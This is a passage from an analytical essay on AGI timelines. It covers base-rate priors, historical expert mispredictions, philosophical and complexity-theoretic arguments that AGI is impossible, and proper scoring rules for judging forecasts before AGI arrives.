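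For AGI, Karnofsky uses an Open Philanthropy report that set aside nearly everything known about AI except how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in and that they had not yet succeeded. The report gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. It adapted an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. In the simplest solution, if something has failed to happen in each of *N* years, the chance that it happens within the next *m* years is

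m / (N + m + 1).

AI research began in earnest in 1956, and AGI has not arrived in the 70 years since. The rule therefore gives a chance of 4 / (70 + 4 + 1), or about 5%, that it arrives in the four years from 2027 to 2030. This version of the rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year, which would have been far too optimistic in 1956. If the chance for the first year was instead 1 in 300, the 1 in the formula becomes 299, and the answer falls to 4 / 373, or about 1%.

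So a sceptic can arrive at a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 without any theory of intelligence. But the calculation leaves out everything researchers have built since 1956. A sceptic who knows about those systems and stays at 1% must think either that they are no more likely to exist if AGI is four years away than if it isn't, or that other evidence cancels them out. Either view might be right, but both need an argument, as does a believer's estimate of 90%.

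How much evidence each of them needs depends on the prior. The table applies Bayes' theorem to show how many times more likely the evidence must be under one view than under the other.

| Prior for AGI by 2030 | Evidence needed to reach 90% | Evidence needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 171 times likelier if AGI is coming | 5 times likelier if it is not |
| 30% | 21 times | 42 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 99 times |

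The believer needs much stronger evidence than the sceptic if the prior is 5%, but the reverse is true if it is 50%. Disputes about the burden of proof are often about which prior in this table to start from, and they would be easier to settle if people stated theirs. For every prior in the table, Lindsay's "approximately zero" would require much stronger evidence than 1% would.

Karnofsky thinks the low-information prior means that forecasters don't bear a giant burden of proof, which seems right, since 8% by 2036 is not negligible. He went further in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), writing that specific arguments for "later than 2100" seemed "reasonably close to nonexistent". But if the prior chance of AGI by 2100 is 20%, the chance that it arrives later or never is 80%. Someone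 who finds the detailed evidence unconvincing can keep their estimate of "later or never" near 80% without a specific argument for a late date. Asking them for one repeats the demand Locke complained of, that people accept a proof or find a better one.

### The pundits who were wrong

Goertzel's appeal to history is an old one. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned it into a rule in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), now known as Clarke's first law. Under this rule, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. Clarke based the rule on examples that included flight and atomic energy.

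The favourite quotation comes from Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester about experiments that broke up atoms by firing particles at them. *Atomic Transmutation* (A. F., 1933), a report in *Nature*, summarised his warning to people who hoped to get power this way: such expectations were "the merest moonshine".

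*The Times* had printed a fuller version, which the physics blog Backreaction reproduces in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Rutherford said that a proton might release more energy than it carried, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Backreaction considers this perfectly reasonable, because he was discussing a new machine that fired beams of protons. Most of the protons hit nothing useful, so the machine consumed far more energy than it released, and no power station today works that way.

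In the same passage, however, Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He had a sound objection to one method, but he dismissed them all. Reactors use neutrons, which have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus without being repelled. The report in *Nature* had already called the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research". Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction later in 1933, and a team in Chicago started the first reactor in 1942. People who argue that AGI is far off because language models have some flaw risk repeating Rutherford's mistake.

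Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin argues, according to Backreaction, that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release the atom's energy and played down the prospect because he feared the weapon that would follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing the release of that energy before the world had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the quotation is not an example of an expert failing to foresee a technology, though Rutherford's private motives are hard to establish.

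Flight provides better examples. In October 1903 the *New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Around the same time the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Within two years Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles. Wilbur himself told a French audience in 1908 that, after a disappointing season with gliders in 1901, he had said to his brother that people would not fly for fifty years.

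Well-informed people did make these mistakes, and Wilbur's shows that even the people building a technology can greatly overestimate how long it will take. But Clarke and Goertzel chose cases in which the technology eventually worked, and doubters have a better record in other cases.

| Doubt | Kind of doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb on long flights, early 1900s | Not with known methods | Wrong by 1905 |
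| Wilbur Wright on human flight, 1901 | Not for fifty years | Wrong by 1903 |
| Rutherford on power from proton beams, 1933 | Not with this method | Right so far |
| Rutherford on power from atoms in general, 1933 | Not with any method | Wrong by 1942 |
| The Paris Academy of Sciences on perpetual motion, 1775 | Impossible | Right so far |
| Doubters of Homi Bhabha's 1955 forecast of controlled fusion energy within two decades | Not soon | Right |
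| Doubters of Wernher von Braun's 1969 plan to land people on Mars in 1982 | Not soon | Right |

This list is no fairer than Clarke's, since it includes some cases because the doubters were right. A fair sample would start from technologies that people proposed in some past year, regardless of what happened next. It would include what supporters and doubters said at the time, including people now forgotten, and separate doubts about a method or a date from claims of impossibility. Technologies that are still undecided would need their own category.

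An invented example shows why the failures matter. Suppose a fair sample contains 100 proposed technologies, of which 20 eventually work. Experts dismissed 18 of the 20 that worked and 72 of the 80 that did not. Of the 90 technologies they dismissed, 18 worked, which is 20%, the same as in the whole sample, so their opinion was no help in predicting which would work. Someone who studied only the successes would find that experts had wrongly dismissed 90% of them, and might conclude that dismissal is a sign that a technology will work. If the experts had dismissed only 10 of the successes and the same 72 failures, 10 of the 82 technologies they dismissed would have worked, or 12%. Their doubts would then have been useful evidence, even though they had wrongly dismissed half the successes.

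Goertzel's history therefore gives a good reply to anyone who says that AGI can't happen because experts doubt it, but it does not show that AGI is likely. Isaac Asimov made a similar point in 1977 when he added a corollary to Clarke's law. He wrote that if the public rallies with great fervour around an idea that distinguished elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right.

### What the human brain shows

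A stronger argument that AGI is possible starts from the brain. People's general intelligence comes from a physical organ that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. So the laws of physics allow matter to be arranged in a way that produces general intelligence, without enormous size or power. Human-level general intelligence already exists, though no one has manufactured it, so Heaven's description of a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything as "a dream, unmoored from reality" doesn't fit the human level.

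The argument works only if the brain's physical workings are enough to explain intelligence, which someone who believes in an immaterial soul may reject. It also leaves open what an intelligent machine would have to be made of. Someone could accept that brains are physical and still think that digital computers can't do what living cells do. They would expect any AGI to come from something more like a biology laboratory. And since the brain is only an example of human-level intelligence, it can't show that anything much more intelligent is possible.

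The brain doesn't show how to build AGI either. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and many inventors who copied the flapping failed. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. This could mean that language models are the wrong approach to AGI, or only that they learn differently from people.

The argument gives no date either. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a human brain, and a child's brain takes about twenty to mature, but we can't infer from either figure how long engineers will need. Cotra tried to base a forecast on such comparisons, and the resulting estimates of the computing required differed by seventeen powers of ten. The Sun runs on fusion, and people have produced it in hydrogen bombs since 1952, yet Bhabha's twenty years ran out in 1975 and no fusion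 power station supplies electricity today. Someone persuaded by the argument from brains can't consistently say that physics forbids AGI, but can consistently say that it is a century away.

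## Do the arguments that AGI is impossible succeed?

The human brain shows that physics allows general intelligence, so anyone who says that no machine will ever have it has to explain why. Several philosophers and scientists have tried. Some pointed to things that computers could not do at the time, and later machines have disproved many of these claims, including much of what Hubert Dreyfus wrote about human skill. Others relied on mathematics. Even an impressive machine can't settle whether Gödel's theorem separates minds from computers, or whether a published proof about learning has a gap in it, so one has to judge those arguments by checking their reasoning for mistakes.

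### Can a machine find anything new?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him. Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a programmer's own mistakes can be surprising. Solving a problem that specialists have failed to solve for years is a better test, because nobody could have put the answer into the machine.

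AI has now passed this test several times. In November 2026 a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, it found the proof on the third day of its run. The proof was verified by Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and Lean confirmed the main result, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 example of a problem that needed a new idea, was proved in November, also with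 AI.

These results refute the claim that a machine can only give back what people have put into it, but they don't show that AI can make discoveries in every field. Mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, and a program can catch a wrong proof, whereas most research can't be checked that way. The successes were also patchy. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. In October the company posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, and Retraction Watch reported that it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Still, few mathematicians could match that record, so it is hard to use as evidence that machines fall short of people.

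### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can do a moderate amount of arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. For a system S, he constructed a statement that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S proved it, the statement would be false. So if S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it can't prove this one, which is therefore true.

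Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic works like some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

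Turing had answered a version of this objection eleven years earlier. He accepted that every machine has such limits but pointed out that nobody had proved people are free of them. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outwits one machine may still lose to another.

The third step is the weak one. A person can see that the system's Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. A machine can establish that too, and computers have checked proofs of Gödel's theorem since the 1980s. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person also has to know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs either. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives Lucas's reply that people's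 inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since we try to correct them when we notice them. But engineers could build a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them.

Two other replies date from the 1960s. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the formal system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence, in which case we could be machines without being able to tell which ones. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would conclude that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

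The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and later claimed that consciousness depends on quantum processes. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out his version step by step, including the premise "I know that I am sound", meaning that one's reasoning never leads to a falsehood. That premise is doubtful, because mathematicians make errors and sometimes have to withdraw papers. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, reviews the history and concludes, as Gödel did, that the theorems alone don't show that the mind is more than a machine.

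Even if Lucas were right, AGI could still arrive. He claimed only that a mind is better than any given machine in one respect, recognising that machine's Gödel sentence, and hardly anyone's work includes doing that. The proofs of 2026 do not affect Lucas's argument, because a machine can solve any number of open problems without proving its own Gödel sentence.

### Skills that nobody can write down

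In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, Dreyfus argued that computers would fail to match human intelligence because human skill doesn't consist of following rules. An instructor may tell a learner to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver goes by the feel of the car and could not state a rule that covers every hill, load and bend. Writing down such a rule would also require rules for when to apply it, and then rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they see directly what matters in a situation, which they can do because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among other people.

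Dreyfus was criticising the AI of his day, in which programmers supplied explicit facts and rules, and the expert systems of the 1980s ran into much the same problems he had described. But a machine can learn a skill without anyone stating the rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, and its programmers could not have written down most of what it had learned about good moves. By the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided his original objection. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body.

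Driving, one of Dreyfus's favourite examples, now supports only part of that doubt. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most drivers would have understood at once why the patrol cars were there, which is the sort of understanding Dreyfus had in mind. His argument still identifies a weakness in these systems, but it no longer gives a good reason to think that machines can't acquire skills nobody can put into words.

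### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a broader argument. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons", and they kept the same core argument in the 2025 second edition. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarizes their argument as saying that building AGI would require emulating in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence, that this system is complex, and that nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them. They conclude that computers will never have general intelligence.

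Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts depend on each other, it draws energy from outside, its boundaries and possible states keep changing, and tiny differences can grow into large ones.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument using the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that is not ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. A bet multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

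0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05.

But a typical player who keeps betting wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 0.9. Their wealth is therefore multiplied by about √0.9, or 0.95, per round, so nearly everyone who plays long enough goes broke even though average wealth rises.

Machine learning has a related difficulty. A system's error on its training data reliably predicts its later error only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as they did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human intelligence because people and their surroundings never stop changing.

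It follows that nobody can guarantee how a system will perform in new conditions, but it may still perform well. People also learn from a limited past, and they often cope when the world changes. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and use "intelligence" to mean the ability to respond well without preparation. But they are also materialists, who think the brain is purely a physical system, so they need to explain what lets the brain cope with change but prevents every machine from doing so.

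The arguments that AGI is impossible are stronger against proposals to simulate a brain particle by particle. Such a simulation would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and a description of everything around them, which nobody could measure. But AI companies aren't trying to do this. They adjust a neural network until its answers improve, without first writing down equations for the ability they want.

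In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) also thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that a perfect model of the brain may not be necessary anyway. In a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Simon (2023) points out that scientists can't solve the equations exactly even for three bodies pulling on each other by gravity, so they approximate. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no approximation could ever be good enough to match people, whose own understanding of the world is only approximate.

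Their case against benchmarks is stronger in places. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as reasons to doubt high scores, but some of the flawed tests had rejected correct programs, which would have lowered the models' scores. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks can't prove AGI impossible.

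Landgrebe and Smith also predict that well-designed tests will show machines unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A new proof of an open problem is such a sequence, because nobody has written it before. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematical manuscripts three days before the date on their paper. They could reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, with fixed rules, and that they were concerned with messier surroundings. That reply would protect their main argument, but they would have to give up the prediction as they worded it.

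In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers he and Landgrebe describe would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." He may be right that such a revolution is unlikely, but that is a much weaker claim than "never". Mathematicians can sometimes rule out every future method, as Ferdinand von Lindemann did in 1882 when he proved that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass. He could prove this because the rules for using those tools are fixed, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's claim covers any mathematics people may invent.

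### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved a theorem that covers every method of machine learning, present or future. Such a theorem would be much harder to answer. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by applying machine learning to examples of human behaviour. They give her perfect data and any learning method she wants. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so that a suitable program exists. They then ask whether Ingenia can find that program in a reasonable time.

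They call this problem AI-by-Learning and define it as follows.

- A situation *s* is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so a larger *n* allows more complicated situations.
- A distribution *D* determines which situations come up and what people do in them. Ingenia can draw examples from it, each pairing a situation with a behaviour.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the smaller set that people might display in situation *s*.
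- Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

P(*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*) ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which *A* must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of which are human-like in each situation. Random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², *A* has to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of finding one isn't negligible.

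van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². If a method takes 2ⁿ steps instead, then at *n* = 100 a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. More precisely, they claim that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has proved that such methods don't exist, since that is the famous question of P versus NP, but most computer scientists are confident that they don't.

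The proof works by contradiction, using another problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of strings of ones and zeros, each labelled 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true: either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this task is computationally hard, and van Rooij and colleagues rely on that result.

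1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings.
4. If the program beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the usual assumptions hold. So Ingenia has no such method.

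Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only superficially.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in step 2. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble anything people do, without any contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

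The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s, and modern encryption depends on something similar. A good cipher is a short program whose output nobody can learn to predict from examples.

To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

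NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a problem, and particular cases can be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, for example, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. To show that AGI is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

They describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. But they also made the task harder by requiring the method to work on every distribution instead of only the human one. The result is a lower bound only if the better data makes the task easier by more than this requirement makes it harder.

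To repair the proof, someone would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary, since people mostly make legal moves when they play chess and follow grammar when they write. Some of it may be hard to learn, such as messages that people have encrypted with a secret key, but AGI wouldn't need to predict those messages, because a person without the key couldn't either.

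A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet did so partly because its design suited images. Children are an even better example because they learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of examples, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gave children the right biases and that engineers may never find them. That is possible, but it is a guess about engineering that the theorem doesn't support. Guerzhoy also notes that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, so it may still turn out to be intractable.

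A successful repair would still leave a way to build AGI, because a machine can match people's abilities without behaving like them. AlphaGo beat human players partly by making moves they would not have considered. An AI trained to find correct proofs doesn't have to imitate mathematicians, since Lean can check its proofs.

The theorem also fits poorly with existing systems. Van Rooij and colleagues say that these systems fail to meet even the low standard in their definition. But a language model that chose at random among 100,000 possible next words would match a human writer's choice about once in 100,000 attempts, and real models do far better than that on documents hundreds of pages long. The researchers tell anyone still impressed by an AI's likeness to people that "you are not testing it critically enough". Testers do sometimes find that an apparent ability disappears under closer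 examination. But if every success only shows that the test was too easy, the sceptics' belief is self-sealing, because no result could count against it.

### Is intelligence a quantity?

Heaven's closing argument in MIT Technology Review, that intelligence isn't a quantity one can keep raising, doesn't rely on a theorem. Leaving aside the objection that AI may stop improving, he says the case for AGI depends on treating intelligence as a commodity that one can get more of with the right data, computing or neural network. His counterexamples are Nobel Prize winners who are really bad at playing the piano or looking after their children.

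Psychologists would only partly agree with Heaven that mental abilities are separate, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, although the correlations are far from perfect. But even if every ability is separate, a company could still train one system in all of them. A physicist may play the piano badly because she had no time to practise, but a company can train a system on both physics and music and then copy it as often as it likes. AGI needs only breadth at roughly a human level. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and coauthors' scale but zero for storing new long-term memories, and its developers could work on its memory without improving its mathematics.

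The argument is stronger against forecasts that rely on a single measure. Someone who extrapolates from programming tasks to all intellectual work assumes that abilities improve together. If they don't, AI could automate programming years before it can practise law or run a hospital ward. This is a good reason to expect AGI later than software tests suggest, but not to think it will never come.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

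Karl Popper thought that some forecasts fail for a logical reason. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. The second premise is the important one. Anyone who could fully describe today an idea that scientists will first have in 2035 would already have the idea.

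AGI may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. If so, anyone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028, or that it won't arrive before 2100, is claiming to know whether someone will have that idea by then. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within months of Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that the human mind will never create the mathematics needed to model complex systems as a whole. Popper's argument suggests that they can't know this, although it can't show that they are wrong.

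Popper's argument also doesn't show that AGI is impossible, since people often make discoveries that no one predicted. Nor did he rule out every forecast. He allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and forecasters can estimate how often discoveries happen without knowing what they will be. If AGI needs only more computing and better engineering, forecasters can extrapolate from present trends, and Popper's argument hardly applies. If it needs an idea as new as Szilard's, they should spread their probabilities over many decades but leave some for the next few years.

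## How can a timeline forecast be scored before AGI arrives?

A forecast that spreads the arrival of AGI over many decades still gives a probability that it arrives in the next few years, and anyone can check that part once those years have passed. Statisticians have methods for scoring forecasts of events that have not happened yet. Hospitals, for example, need to evaluate survival forecasts while some of the patients are still alive.

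### Scoring the years that have passed

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950, is a penalty of

(p − y)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit it to a 1952 paper by Good, the codebreaker who kept revising his date for an ultraintelligent machine. Lower is better on both.

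Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state exactly what they believe. Cruder penalties can reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between p and y. Someone who thought an event 60% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for claiming to be certain. With the Brier score, the same person would expect a lower penalty for saying 60% (0.24) than for claiming to be certain (0.40).

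To apply this to AGI, suppose that two forecasters agreed on a definition and a date, and the date has passed without AGI.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI by the date | 10% | 60% |
| Brier penalty | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.60² = 0.36 |
| Log penalty | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 |

A gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened and B gave it 0.4, so the evidence favours A's view by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 to 1, even though B's Brier penalty is 36 times A's. A reader who had trusted them equally should now put 69% of that trust in A. The difference between their log penalties, 0.81, is the natural logarithm of 2.25, so it measures the strength of the evidence directly, but the ratio between two penalties doesn't measure it.

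Statisticians call an event "right-censored" if it has not happened by the time of grading. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, show that a score can then test only the part of the forecast that covers the time elapsed. If two people each gave AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2026, and it has not arrived by then, they get the same score even if one put the other 90% on 2027 and the other on the 2090s. This seriously limits how well timelines can be judged, because the years people argue about most are still to come.

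Grading only the forecasts whose events have happened would be a mistake. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, tried this on a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually break. After four months about 21% had failed, and scoring only those products gave the best marks to a forecaster who always predicted failure too early. Grading only predictions about things AI has already done would likewise favour whoever expects everything soon.

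Forecasters who publish only a median can be scored too, by counting the years since that date passed without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, a forecaster whose median was the end of 2028 has a penalty of two years so far, while one whose median was 2035 has no penalty yet.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty events, about fourteen should occur. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so we can only test a forecaster's calibration on their forecasts of other things. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The encyclopedia article *Scoring rule* explains how to split a proper score into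 the difficulty of the questions, the forecaster's calibration, and their ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

### Why waiting flatters the sceptic

Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving each year, a believer gives it 5%, and it arrives in year 21. Each of the twenty years without AGI adds a penalty of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the sceptic's score and −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the believer's.

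| | Sceptic (1% a year) | Believer (5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Log penalty for twenty empty years | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Penalty for year 21, when AGI arrives | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| Total | 4.81 | 4.02 |

The sceptic would have been ahead of the believer throughout those twenty years until the last, when the believer would have taken the lead. The believer would finish ahead if AGI arrived at any point in roughly the first forty years. A forecaster who gives AGI too low a probability can therefore have the better score until it arrives.

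The sceptic's early lead is still real evidence. Twenty years without AGI favour the 1% view by about 2.3 to 1, and the lead will keep growing if AGI never comes. But it would be a mistake to count being ahead for twenty years as twenty separate wins.

Under the log score, a sceptic who gives AGI a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if AGI arrives, which no later forecasts can offset. A forecast of one in a billion, a possible reading of Lindsay's "approximately zero", would receive a penalty of 20.7. The Brier score penalises such forecasts much less. Over the same twenty-one years, the believer's Brier penalties add up to 0.95, the 1% sceptic's to 0.98 and the 0% sceptic's to exactly 1, so the score hardly distinguishes "unlikely" from "impossible". Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so a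 grader should choose the score before finding out which forecaster it favours.

The grading date also matters. In a simulation by Taggart and colleagues, a well-informed forecaster who always predicted failure too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one when graded at six months, but worse when graded at twelve.

### Scoring milestones on the way

Before AGI arrives, people can score forecasts of earlier events, such as AI passing a difficult exam. The results are evidence about AGI timelines only if people who disagree about the timelines also disagree about the milestone. By Bayes' theorem, if both sides thought a milestone was 90% likely, reaching it doesn't change the odds of one side being right over the other. The two sides often agree about milestones, since someone who expects AGI in 2070 may also expect AI to master every existing test soon, but think the tests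 are a poor guide to general intelligence.

A milestone can also bear on only one step of an argument. About half the questions in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 concerned tests related to AI research. Epoch AI says the survey helps to track something like the *AI 2027* view, in which automating that research leads to a surge in AI abilities. High scores on those tests would do little to persuade Tadepalli, who expects the delay to come later, when AI has to learn medicine or law.

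The safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky chose a milestone on which they disagreed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A gold medal would have favoured Yudkowsky's view by at least 2 to 1. If Yudkowsky's estimate was exactly 16%, failure to win gold would have favoured Christiano's view by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.92/0.84). In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

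Christiano also did something that few forecasters do, and said beforehand what the result would mean. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. To be consistent, he should then have been ready to lower it slightly, to about 23.7%, if no AI had won gold, because

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%.

Even so, reaching the milestone depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. With slightly different problems, the same models could have missed gold or won it more impressively.

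### Measuring pace against a scenario

*AI 2027* contains enough figures and dates for another kind of test. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe it in four steps:

1. Write a detailed scenario of how you think events will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the scenario. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the scenario to match.

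In its simplest form, the pace is

progress made / progress the scenario predicted for the same period.

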